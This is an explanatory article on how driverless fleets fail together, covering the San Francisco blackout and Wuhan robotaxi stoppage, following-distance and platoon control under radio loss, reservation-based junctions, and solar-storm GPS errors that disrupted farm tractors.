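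The load in San Francisco was probably much lighter than in the invented example. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, they would have taken about 58 hours of work. Spread evenly between noon and the suspension of service, that work would have occupied 10 agents. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. At the time, they supported more than 2,500 cars across the country, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

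So the total number of crossings doesn't explain the backlog. The requests must have been heavily bunched or taken much longer than 30 seconds, or few agents must have been free to answer them. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars. Smith suggests that companies may also have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests once these exceed capacity, so that delays keep growing beyond what a shortage of staff alone would cause.

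### What the cars have in common

The blackout caused a common-cause failure, because a single event stopped many cars together. Human drivers met the same dark signals. Presumably some hesitated and others drove through without stopping, but one driver's mistake didn't make the driver at the next junction more likely to repeat it. Human errors are not completely independent, since black ice or holiday drinking affects many people at once. But the autonomous cars all ran the same software and relied on the same 70 people for answers.

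In a large fleet, even a weak correlation between cars can leave many of them stuck at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of being stuck at any moment. On average 10 are stuck, and if the cars are independent, the number usually stays between 4 and 16. The variance of the number stuck is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of cars, p the chance that one is stuck and ρ the correlation between any two of them. With a correlation of only 0.1, the average is still 10, but the standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 32, so many dozens of cars will sometimes be stuck at once. In a fleet of ten cars, the same correlation would raise the standard deviation by less than 40%. A small pilot project can therefore run for years without revealing a problem that would be serious in a fleet of 1,000.

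The software version is the most obvious thing a fleet shares. The Waymo release that caused the school-bus fault reached most of the fleet within about a month. A map error, such as the mislabelled lane edge in the Cruise crash, affects every car that uses that map on that street. Cars may also depend on the same mobile network, satellite signals, depots, and data centre for trips and routes.

A single event can also disable several systems that a fleet depends on. The power cut on 20 December darkened traffic signals, hit Waymo's facilities and reportedly took down mobile service. A second mobile operator would be a poor backup if its masts relied on the same substation as the first operator's.

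### Wuhan, and stoppages without a fault

The largest confirmed stoppage outside the United States came on 31 March 2026, when Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026) reported the police's preliminary finding that a "system malfunction" had stopped more than 100 cars. Nobody was injured. Some passengers let themselves out, but others were afraid to because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger's screen showed a five-minute wait for staff, but nobody came. Some people were stuck for nearly two hours, according to Chinese media cited in The Standard's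 *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

The police did not explain what had malfunctioned. A recorded message in one car cited a "network issue", according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, and Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication breakdown was more likely. A commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the cars lost their link to the company's servers, which triggered a fallback rule to stop where they were, but it gives no source. If it is right, the rule that stopped one car safely on a side street also stopped a hundred at once, some of them on a ring road. The outage led China to suspend robotaxi authorisations for several months; they had been restored by July, according to San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*.

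Autonomous cars can also jam a city without malfunctioning. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymos made a bad holiday traffic jam in San Francisco worse on 4 July 2026, and that Mayor Lurie raised the matter with the state.

On 18 November 2026, several Waymos got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and held up traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo paused its Bay Area service at around 11 am, and said it had tracked the storm and reduced the number of cars on the road beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. It seems to have acted earlier than it did after the substation fire the previous December, though a storm gives more warning than a fire.

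### Shortening the queue

As its main remedy, Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests about dark signals. This makes sense because a signal that looks dark in a known blackout almost certainly is dark, so the agent's answer adds little. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, goes further and argues that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been free to drive without confirmation, according to Mass Transit.

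Whether he is right depends on how often an agent's answer prevents a mistake. If agents prevent one mistake in every 10,000 crossings, going without them for the 7,000 crossings that day would have added less than one mistake, which seems acceptable for keeping the streets clear. If they prevent one in every 100, it would have added 70. Agents also give wrong answers, as one did about the Austin school bus.

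An operator could also keep the confirmations but share the answers between cars. Every car arriving at a junction can use the same answer about whether the signal is dark, although whether the junction is clear must be checked for each car. If the invented fleet had 200 dark junctions and an agent checked each one every 10 minutes, the checks would take 10 agents, however many cars drove through. But a wrong answer would mislead every car at that junction, just as a wrongly marked region would mislead every car in it.

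The order in which the cars get answers also matters. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. GSMinfo's summary mentions six Waymos at one junction near Fisherman's Wharf and seven at Alamo Square. If ten cars are stopped nose to tail, answering the front one may free the whole line, but answering the fifth first achieves nothing. Smith points out that choosing the right order is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a form of triage for operational problems, which might help.

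Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. In the invented example, a useful alert would go off when 24 agents are busy instead of 8, before anyone has to wait. In San Francisco, nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. Waymo says it didn't want to cancel trips in progress, but it could have stopped accepting new ones sooner.

Hiring enough agents for the worst hour is expensive, since the invented company would need 91 people when it normally needs 8. A national pool helps with a local blackout, because agents can switch from quiet cities to the one in trouble, but it doesn't help with a fault that affects every city at once. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA who is now at George Mason University, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for such cases, according to Insurance Journal.

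A company can limit the damage from a faulty software update by sending it to a few cars first. If the update stops every car that receives it, ten cars will stop instead of a thousand. Rare faults are harder to catch this way. If a fault shows up once per 1,000 days of driving by one car, there is only a 7% chance of seeing it in a week with ten cars, and about a 50% chance with a hundred. Staged updates also don't help in a blackout, which affects cars running old and new versions alike.

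### Proof before the earthquake

Koopman described the blackout as a warning and said regulators should now demand "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly", according to Insurance Journal. He and Cummings want operators to need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. Koopman also suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials.

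Waymo apologised at the March hearing for its poor communication with the city. In January, however, it had told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's new rules needed to address. It argued that its cars had recognised the dark signals in the vast majority of cases and that it had already identified improvements. It also pointed to its incident managers, who are on duty around the clock and can call on more than 100 specialists.

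Koopman's argument is more convincing. Waymo's changes mostly address dark traffic signals, and they rely on the cars and the company still being able to communicate. An earthquake could cut the network, block streets with rubble and keep retrieval crews from reaching the cars. If 800 cars stopped and 40 crews needed half an hour for each, clearing them all would take 10 hours. At that rate, the 63 retrievals in December would have taken less than an hour. Smith and another law professor, Matthew Wansley, had already called for emergency planning that covers lost communications and overwhelmed retrieval crews. A federal advisory committee, since disbanded, recommended this kind of scenario planning in late 2024.

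California has given officials more power over the fleets. State law now requires each company to have an emergency telephone line. The company must answer within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must have an overview of all its cars on the road, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Under rules that the Department of Motor Vehicles approved in April, officials can send electronic orders to clear an area (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). A further bill, SB 1246, would set standards for remote operators and for technicians who deal with stopped cars on the spot. It was awaiting a vote in the state Assembly in August (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*). Conklin lobbies for the League of California Cities, which supports the bill.

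These powers would have helped in December 2025, when the city's staff were on hold. But answering a call quickly doesn't ensure that a stalled car gets moved. Since 2024, calls from San Francisco's traffic centre to Waymo about stalled cars have taken about 20 minutes on average, according to *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026). An electronic order to leave an area is also useless if it can't reach the cars or if they can't find a way out.

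Local technicians could still act if the network failed, provided there were enough of them. A better safeguard is a car that can leave the traffic lane without help. A draft mandatory Chinese standard would require cars to cope by themselves when communications or remote assistance fail, according to the commentary on Wuhan. Smith thinks that a car that simply pauses in a live lane while it waits for an answer, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at automation level 3 instead of level 4.

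A company can test most of what would go wrong for its fleet in an earthquake without waiting for one. It could put 100 cars on a closed site with traffic lights switched off and lanes blocked, disconnect the cars from the network without warning, and have city officials count how many are still in a traffic lane ten minutes later.

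## What goes wrong when vehicles are built to trust one another?

The Waymos that got stuck in the San Francisco blackout shared software and remote staff, but each still used its own sensors to keep clear of other vehicles. For decades engineers have proposed that vehicles also rely on each other to respond at once, brake equally hard and announce their intentions by radio. They could then drive much closer together, and the same road could carry far more traffic. But they would have less room to cope with surprises such as a worn tyre, a patch of ice or a message that never arrives.

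### What a short gap costs

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They wanted to express the legal duty of reasonable care mathematically, so that a company could prove its cars would never cause a crash. They accept that no car can be guaranteed to avoid every crash, because a car boxed in by traffic can't stop others from hitting it. They also wanted the rules to ensure that nobody crashes if everybody follows them, a property they call "utopia".

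Under the first rule, a car must leave enough room to stop if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. The minimum gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

where v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at b_max at most. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

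The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking, and the third is its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, because the front car also moves forward while it stops. Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, derives the formula and points out that the original proof miscounted the distance covered during the response time. The formula above counts it in full. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*, a car should brake as soon as the gap falls below the minimum, and keep braking until it has restored the gap or stopped.

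The table applies the formula to two cars travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The leader brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and the follower may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during its response time. The last column shows how many cars, each 5 metres long, one lane could carry per hour at that spacing.

| Follower's response time | Follower's braking (m/s²) | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
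|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 | 79 m | 1,280 |
| 0.1 s | 8 | 4 m | 12,300 |
| 0.1 s | 7 | 12 m | 6,400 |
| 0.1 s | 5 | 38 m | 2,500 |

A follower that responds almost instantly and brakes as hard as its leader needs only a twentieth of the cautious follower's gap, and the lane carries nearly ten times as many cars. But if the follower's tyres then allow it to brake at only 7 metres per second squared instead of 8, it needs three times the gap it left. About two seconds into the stop, it hits the leader at a relative speed of about 3 metres per second. That might be a mild bump by itself, but both cars are still doing at least 50 km/h and more cars are following just as closely.

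The cautious gap also protects against events that the formula leaves out. Suppose the leader hits a fallen load and stops instantly instead of braking at 8 m/s². The 79-metre gap was calculated for a follower that brakes at only 4 m/s². If the follower's brakes can manage 8 m/s², it stops after about 75 metres, just short of the wreck. A follower 4 metres back hits the wreck at the full 30 m/s.

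Even ordinary driving requires some trust. According to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), people assume that the car ahead will brake like a normal car, not a racing car, and a vehicle that allowed for racing-car braking would keep extremely long gaps. The values chosen for the braking limits b_min and b_max therefore set the balance between safety and usefulness, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted companies to settle them with regulators.

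The right values change from one stretch of road to the next. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that a change in the environment can make a situation unsafe even when every vehicle has followed the RSS rules. The last row of the table could describe a leader braking on dry tarmac while its follower is still on wet leaves. Neither car has broken a rule or misjudged the other, but the follower now needs a gap of 38 metres. Keeping that gap all the time would remove most of the extra capacity.

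### One stopped car in a busy junction

*Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) uses a simulation to show what can go wrong at a junction that needs no traffic lights when all the cars drive themselves. Each approaching car radios a computer called the intersection manager to request a reservation, giving its size, expected arrival time and speed, and the direction in which it will leave. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across it. If no other car has reserved any tile on that path for the same moment, the manager grants the request. Otherwise it refuses, and the car has to send another request.

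Cars can then cross from all directions at once, often missing each other by very little. The manager reserves slightly more space than each car occupies, to allow for small errors in position. A lost message causes only a delay, because a car without a reservation may not enter. However, a car has to ignore what its sensors detect in the junction while it crosses, or it would brake for every planned near miss.

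Dresner and Stone then made one car stop suddenly at a random place in the junction. Any car that touched it also stopped and became an obstacle for the rest. They ran each simulation for another 60 seconds and counted the crashed cars, including the first. In the largest junction, with six lanes in each of the four directions, about ten cars arrived every second.

They also tested two safety measures. In one, the manager stops granting reservations as soon as it registers a crash. In the other, it also broadcasts an alarm, and cars that receive it start responding to their sensors again. The table gives the average number of crashed cars.

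| | Six lanes, all driverless | Six lanes, 5% human drivers | Three lanes, all driverless | Three lanes, 5% human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 90.9 | 49.3 | 27.9 | 19.3 |
| No new reservations | 3.23 | 2.35 | 2.63 | 2.23 |
| Alarm also reaches 60% of cars | 2.69 | 1.98 | 1.89 | 1.72 |
| Alarm also reaches every car | 1.77 | 1.50 | 1.36 | 1.22 |

Without the measures, cars kept driving into the wreckage until it filled the junction and extended beyond it. In the six-lane runs, cars were still crashing a minute later. With the measures, no car crashed more than 15 seconds after the first crash.

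Most of the safety benefit came from refusing reservations, although this can't help the cars that already have one. Those cars carried on, and the first cars without a reservation stopped short of the junction about three seconds after the crash. The alarm helps in those first seconds. Cars that receive it brake only if they detect an imminent collision and otherwise drive clear, because a car that stops in the middle of the junction is another obstacle.

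Dresner and Stone give two reasons why fewer cars crashed when human drivers were present. The manager has to keep whole paths clear for human drivers with a green light, so it schedules fewer near misses. The simulated human drivers also watch the road, whereas the driverless cars in these runs still drove into the pile whenever a change of lights opened a path for them. Both reasons are plausible, but these runs also had only a third of the traffic, which could account for the whole difference. The number of crashed cars fell by 46% while the number of arriving cars fell by 67%, so a larger share of the arriving cars crashed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adding a few human drivers makes such a junction safer.

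### Would it still be safer overall?

Dresner and Stone argue that fewer cars would crash under the new system than today. They take the worst result with the measures in place, 3.23 cars per incident, and assume that an accident today involves only one car. Fewer cars would then crash if the system made accidents about 70% rarer. According to a 2002 report for the US Federal Highway Administration, driver error caused more than 95% of accidents. If driverless cars eliminated all of those, the number of crashed cars would fall by more than 80%, even if each of the remaining 5% of accidents involved 3.23 cars.

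The arithmetic is right, and counting only one car per accident today favours human drivers. But the result depends heavily on the safety measures working. Without them, 5% as many accidents with 90.9 cars in each would mean about 4.5 times as many crashed cars as today.

The break-even point also depends on how many accidents the technology prevents. With 95% fewer accidents, the system breaks even at an average of 20 cars per incident, which it would still achieve if the measures failed completely in about one incident in five. With 80% fewer, which is close to the reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports, it breaks even at 5 cars, and the measures could fail in only about one incident in fifty. Driverless cars make errors of their own, as the San Francisco dragging and the closed freeway lanes showed, so 80% seems more realistic.

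The simulated manager also detects every crash immediately, because the crashed car sends a signal. Dresner and Stone admit that this is a significant assumption and that detecting a crash with cameras would take longer. In the six-lane junction, about 1.5 cars crashed per second on average, so a five-second delay in detection would add roughly seven or eight cars to the number that crash.

The number of cars that crash is also a poor measure of injuries. Dresner and Stone added up the squares of the crash speeds as a rough measure of damage, and refusing reservations reduced that total by a factor of more than 25. The total halved again when the alarm reached every car. But they simulated only one kind of fault, a car that stops dead. They left stuck accelerators, locked steering and failed brakes for later work. They also made only one car fail at a time, so the results don't cover a common-cause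 failure, such as a disturbance to satellite positioning that puts many cars slightly out of place at once.

So the conclusion is reasonable for a junction where crashed cars reliably transmit a warning and faults come one at a time. The most useful part of the design is that a car that receives no messages has to wait outside the junction. That is harder to arrange on a motorway, where a car that stops receiving messages from the vehicle ahead is already close behind it and moving fast.

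### Keeping a line of cars steady

A platoon is a line of vehicles that follow each other closely under automatic control. Engineers usually describe the spacing by the time gap, which is the time a vehicle needs to cover the distance to the vehicle ahead. At 30 metres per second, a time gap of 0.7 seconds is a distance of 21 metres.

A platoon also needs string stability, meaning that a disturbance doesn't grow as it passes back along the line. If the leader briefly slows by 1 metre per second and each car slows by 10% more than the one ahead of it, the eleventh car slows by 2.6 metres per second and the thirty-first by 17. At motorway speed, a small change at the front of a long line would make cars near the back brake hard.

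Adaptive cruise control, common in ordinary cars, uses radar to hold a gap to the vehicle ahead. Each car can respond only after the one in front of it has changed speed, so the delays add up. *Impact of Communication Loss on MPC based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Razzaghpour, Shahram and colleagues, 2021) simulated a line of 15 cars whose leader slowed from 20 to 15 metres per second. The whole line took about 15 seconds to adjust with radar alone, but less than 10 with vehicle-to-vehicle communication, in which the cars radio each other their speed and acceleration.

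Jeroen Ploeg and colleagues in the Netherlands developed a controller of this kind and tried it on six passenger cars. Alsuhaim, Rayamajhi and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Time Headway in Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control to Network Reliability*, use a version of it. Each follower aims for a gap of r + hv, where r is the gap at standstill, h the time gap and v its own speed. It then changes its acceleration at the rate

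(u − a + k_p e + k_d ė) / h

Here u is the acceleration sent by radio from the car ahead, and a is the follower's own acceleration. The error e is the actual gap minus the desired one, ė is how fast that error is changing, and k_p and k_d are constants that set how strongly the follower reacts. The radar measures the error, which appears only once the car ahead has changed speed. The radio message can arrive sooner because it may contain the acceleration that the car ahead is about to apply, so the follower can begin to brake at almost the same moment as the car ahead.

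If the messages stop, the controller no longer receives u and the car reverts to ordinary adaptive cruise control. In Ploeg and colleagues' analysis, the shortest time gap at which the line is string stable then rises from 0.7 seconds to more than 3, or from 21 metres to more than 90 at 30 metres per second. These values depend on the controller and on how quickly the car responds. Razzaghpour and colleagues, for example, found a shortest gap of only about 0.5 seconds for radar-based cruise control.

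A line of vehicles that loses string stability doesn't necessarily crash. Ordinary adaptive cruise control wasn't string stable either in road tests cited by Razzaghpour and colleagues, and people use it every day. But these drivers normally leave longer gaps than a platoon would, and their cars don't all lose an input at the same moment.

### When the radio goes quiet

If ten cars in a platoon lose their radio link at 30 metres per second and try to widen every gap from 21 to 90 metres, the line must grow by more than 600 metres. If each car drives 2 metres per second slower than the one ahead, this takes about 35 seconds, and the last car has to slow to 12 metres per second (43 km/h) on a motorway. Widening the gaps over several minutes would be gentler, but the line would be unstable for longer.

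Ploeg, Semsar-Kazerooni and colleagues proposed a compromise in *Graceful Degradation of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015). When the radio link fails, the follower uses its radar to estimate the leader's acceleration, which it would normally receive by radio. In principle this is simple, because the leader's acceleration equals the follower's own plus the rate at which their relative speed is changing.

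In practice the radar readings are too noisy to use directly. In Alsuhaim and colleagues' simulation, the relative speed has a typical error of about 0.3 metres per second. Calculating acceleration from two readings a tenth of a second apart would give a typical error of about 4.5 metres per second squared, as large as the deceleration in fairly hard braking. The follower therefore uses a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction of the leader's motion with each new measurement. This removes most of the noise, but the estimate then lags behind the leader's actual motion.

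Ploeg and colleagues found that their fallback damped disturbances better than ordinary adaptive cruise control. Alsuhaim and colleagues point out that it still didn't achieve string stability, because the cars kept their short time gap despite having poorer information. Estimating the leader's acceleration makes the sudden loss of the link less dangerous, but the cars still need to increase their time gap.

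Alsuhaim and colleagues add that second step by lengthening the time gap as the link becomes less reliable. Their cars expect a message every tenth of a second. If one goes missing, the follower keeps using the last value for up to 0.3 seconds, then switches to the radar estimate. Such a short loss does little harm, because even if the leader starts braking at 8 metres per second squared just after its last message, the gap shrinks by only 36 centimetres in 0.3 seconds. A follower without radar that kept a steady speed would close a 21-metre gap in about 2.3 seconds. In simulation, the platoon stayed string stable throughout and carried more traffic than one that always kept the longest gap it might need.

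Their method monitors for runs of lost messages, because losses tend to come in bursts. Razzaghpour and colleagues treated each loss as independent of the others, and their platoons coped well with losing 60% of messages. With 25 cars, the average difference between the fastest and the slowest car was 0.26 metres per second when the cars kept a constant time gap, and 0.67 when they kept a constant distance of 15 metres. Both spacing methods did better than radar alone. But at that loss rate, if losses are independent, a car misses ten messages in a row only about 0.6% of the time. A link that failed completely for 36 seconds of every minute would also lose 60% of its messages, but would be far harder to handle.

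Messages are also more likely to collide when many vehicles are transmitting nearby, according to Alsuhaim and colleagues, and an attacker could jam the channel. The link may therefore be least reliable on crowded roads, where short gaps between vehicles are most useful.

### How close real cars have come

*Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Variable Time Headway for Graceful Degradation* (Böhm, Schöneberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that adjusts to delayed messages as well as lost ones. Each car follows an imaginary vehicle, whose position and speed it calculates from several real cars ahead. When messages arrive slightly late, the car changes how much weight it gives each of those cars. If that isn't enough, it drops back, much as Zarrouki and colleagues' model car kept a longer gap after losing a sensor.

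The researchers tested this on four one-tenth-scale cars moving at up to about 1 metre per second, and artificially delayed the messages. The first increase in delay had no visible effect on the spacing. After a second increase, the last car lengthened its time gap from the intended 0.8 seconds, then shortened it again once the link improved.

The result is encouraging, but the proof is incomplete. Böhm and colleagues prove that each car's controller remains stable. They guarantee that the cars won't collide only when the delay is constant and the gaps have settled. They leave the period when a gap is changing for future work, although that is when a platoon with a failing link most needs the guarantee. They also stress that string stability, which limits how much a disturbance grows from car to car, doesn't by itself rule out collisions. If the gap is short enough, a disturbance can close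 it without growing.

Full-size cars have driven much closer together at low speed. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that let an ordinary diesel Mercedes follow another car away from a standstill at a distance of 2.95 metres. The aim was to let a queue of cars move off together when a traffic light turns green. Several hundred trials on the former Berlin Tegel airfield passed without a critical situation. The drivers found the distance uncomfortable at first but came to trust the system.

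Low speed explains much of this. By the RSS formula, a follower at 30 km/h that responds in 0.2 seconds can avoid hitting its leader from a gap of 2.95 metres, even if it brakes at only 6.8 m/s² while the leader brakes at 8 m/s². At 108 km/h, it would have to brake harder than its leader, at about 8.7 m/s², to avoid a collision from the same gap.

Massow and colleagues gave up strict string stability and limited platoon length instead. In the main tests, the follower's peak acceleration command was 3.1% to 7.6% higher than the leader's, depending on the settings. If every further car added the same percentage, a platoon whose leader accelerates at 2 m/s² could have between 7 and 17 cars without the last one exceeding 3.3 m/s², which the researchers regard as the limit for comfort. To enforce such a limit on length, each car would add one to a count received from the car ahead, and the first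 car over the limit would drop back to a longer gap.

With a livelier petrol car in front, the excess rose to between 10% and 16%. At 15%, the same calculation gives a limit of only four cars. All of these limits are extrapolations, because the trials used a single follower. The researchers also avoided maximum braking and left more room for their braking tests, which reached 4 metres per second squared. They conclude that real gaps must allow for differences in brakes and tyres, which adds back some of the distance the controller saves.

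### What is on the road today

Driverless taxis mostly don't depend on this kind of trust. They set their following distance by what their own sensors can measure. If a taxi loses its link to the company, it may block a street, but it won't be left a few metres behind a vehicle whose braking it can no longer predict. No large driverless fleet is known to use reservation-based junctions or to drive in close platoons.

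Most work on cooperative driving has not gone beyond trials. Razzaghpour and colleagues mention a Californian research programme's demonstration of an eight-car platoon in 1997, and later truck platoons in Japan. Massow and colleagues cite a more recent test on a suburban road, in which cars communicated with traffic lights and followed each other at time gaps of 0.6 seconds. They also cite an experiment with 100 connected cars on an open road. The shortest time gap they know of between real cars of different types is 0.3 seconds.

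A few carmakers have sold simpler versions. In 2015 Toyota introduced a cruise control in Japan that uses acceleration data from a similarly equipped car ahead, and falls back on radar when there isn't one. Volkswagen later gave the Golf a radio that exchanges hazard warnings with other vehicles, but the driver still has to respond to them. In both cases, losing the link removes a benefit but doesn't put the car in danger.

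One obstacle to anything more ambitious is that both vehicles need the equipment. If 10% of cars have a compatible radio and are spread randomly through traffic, only 1% of neighbouring pairs can communicate. An operator with thousands of cars could avoid this problem where its cars often follow one another. It would also know how each car brakes, which makes a short gap easier to justify. But cars of the same model, with the same tyres and software, are also likely to brake worse than assumed at the same time, such as on a wet morning.

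## What would a solar storm do to driverless traffic?

A strong solar storm can shift GPS positions by metres or tens of metres across much of a continent in one afternoon. Few other events could cause position errors in so many vehicles at once. Today's robotaxis would probably keep driving, because they locate themselves mainly with lidar, cameras and maps. This is an inference, since no operator has published a record of how its cars behaved in a solar storm. Vehicles that steer by satellite would go off course or stop, as GPS-guided tractors did in the American Midwest in May 2024.

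### From the Sun to a wrong position

The chain of events starts with a coronal mass ejection, a cloud of charged particles and magnetic field that the Sun throws out, often together with a flare. The cloud usually takes one to three days to reach the Earth. If its magnetic field points south, it strongly disturbs the Earth's field and causes a geomagnetic storm. Energetic particles then enter the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere that GPS signals pass through.

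A GPS receiver measures how long the signals from at least four satellites took to arrive, then calculates the position and clock setting that fit all of those times. Free electrons in the ionosphere delay each signal, which adds an error of

40.3 × N / f² metres

to the measured distance. Here N is the number of electrons in a column one square metre across between the satellite and the receiver, and f is the radio frequency in hertz. Scientists count the electrons in units of 10¹⁶ per square metre, and at the main GPS frequency of 1,575 MHz each unit adds about 16 centimetres. Griffin, Knipp and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA*, report that on the night of 10 May 2024 the count under the brightest aurora jumped from less than 10 units to more than 60. By the formula, the error for a satellite directly overhead grew from about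 1.6 metres to almost 10.

The storm shifts the horizontal position because some signals cross denser patches than others and are delayed longer. If it delayed all the signals equally, the calculation would absorb the delay into the clock setting and the horizontal position would hardly change. A receiver that uses two frequencies can remove most of the position error, because the lower frequency is delayed longer in a known ratio.

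Using two frequencies helps much less with scintillation, in which small irregularities in the ionosphere scatter the signal and make it flicker. Precise receivers track the individual waves of the signal, each 19 centimetres long, and flickering makes them lose count. The receiver can then calculate a wrong position, or none if it loses the signals of too many satellites.

### What two storms did to GPS

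*Spatio‐Temporal Evolution of Mid‐Latitude GPS Scintillation and Position Errors* reports that during the May 2024 solar storm, GPS position errors reached 70 metres in the central United States and 10 to 20 metres in the Southwest on 10 May. The next day, errors still reached 10 metres. Waqar Younas and colleagues at Boston University measured the errors using close to 100 receivers fixed to the ground across the United States to track the motion of tectonic plates, according to Live Science's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* (2025). Because the receivers were fixed, any apparent movement over a few hours had to be an error.

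The 70-metre figure applies to precise point positioning, in which a receiver works alone but uses very accurate data on the satellites' orbits and clocks. Another method compares the receiver's signals with those at a reference station whose position is known. *Severe Mid-Latitude GPS Scintillation and Position Errors During the Recent Major Storms*, by Younas, Nishimura and colleagues, reports that errors at one Kansas station approached 60 metres with precise point positioning and 30 metres with the reference-station method.

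*Impact of the May 2024 Extreme Geomagnetic Storm on the Ionosphere* (Danilchuk, Yasyukevich and colleagues, 2025) reports much smaller errors in the same storm, of more than 1 to 1.5 metres in North America. The study also used precise point positioning, with data from more than 6,000 stations worldwide. The results presumably differ partly because 70 metres was the worst reading in the worst place, while the lower figure describes conditions across the continent. The two teams may also have handled interrupted signals differently. A car in Kansas that afternoon could therefore have misjudged its position by between about 1 and 70 metres, depending on its receiver and software.

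The second storm struck on the night of 11 to 12 November 2025. Endawoke Yizengaw of The Aerospace Corporation and his colleagues studied it with aurora cameras and networks of ground receivers, and published their results in *Geophysical Research Letters* in 2026. ScienceAlert's *A Solar Storm Caused GPS Chaos Across The US* reports that they found horizontal errors of more than 10 metres in some regions, and strong scintillation between about 80 and 120 degrees west (roughly the longitudes of Pittsburgh and Reno). Gizmodo's *A Solar Superstorm Caused a GPS Glitch* reports that the disturbances reached as far south as Florida.

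The May 2024 storm was stronger than the November 2025 storm. Griffin and colleagues rate the May storm G5, the top rating, while a Space Daily article quoted in RNT Foundation's *November 2025 geomagnetic superstorm 30 ft GPS errors (farming impacts)* (2026) rates the November storm G4. Tangermann (2026), in *Researchers Alarmed as GPS Readings Suddenly Veer Off by 33 Feet*, wrongly calls the November storm the strongest in over two decades.

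The November study made the news largely because of what it might mean for driverless cars. TechRadar's *Researchers report on a solar storm that caused a GPS glitch* quotes the researchers as saying that errors of just 1 to 2 metres can cause "catastrophic issues" for autonomous vehicles. This is true of a vehicle that steers by satellite alone. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 75 centimetres to spare on each side, so an error of 1 metre can put it over the line. But many autonomous vehicles don't steer this way, so the claim doesn't hold for autonomous vehicles in general. TechRadar also notes that the study gives no details of incidents with self-driving cars, so the headlines about crashes went beyond what the researchers had measured.

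### The tractors

Farm machinery provides a natural experiment. US farmers used automated guidance on 72% of planted acreage, according to the latest statistics that Griffin and colleagues cite. The guidance steers the tractor in straight parallel lines, and a farmer in the cab turns it at the end of each row. Many systems receive constant corrections from a fixed station, which makes them accurate to within centimetres, according to 404 Media's *Solar Storm Knocks Out Farmers' Tractor GPS Systems During Peak Planting Season*.

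On 10 May 2024 some of these tractors jolted, froze or had trouble steering, as *How the sun threatens your nuts* describes. Farmers told researchers that their tractors veered 10 to 20 metres off course or lost their position completely, according to NSF's *Space weather impacts on GPS extend to polar regions*. Kevin Kenney, a farmer in Nebraska, told 404 Media that all the tractors were shut down at the ends of the field. Many farmers suspected a mechanical fault until they talked to friends, according to MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars* (2026).

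The outage cost farmers money because corn planted later yields less. farmdoc daily's *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?* (2024) gives figures for a rough calculation. A 12-row planter covers 20 acres an hour, so a four-hour outage leaves 80 acres unplanted. If the farmer can't plant those acres until the end of May, the yield falls about 10% below its potential, a loss of $90 an acre, or $7,200 in total.

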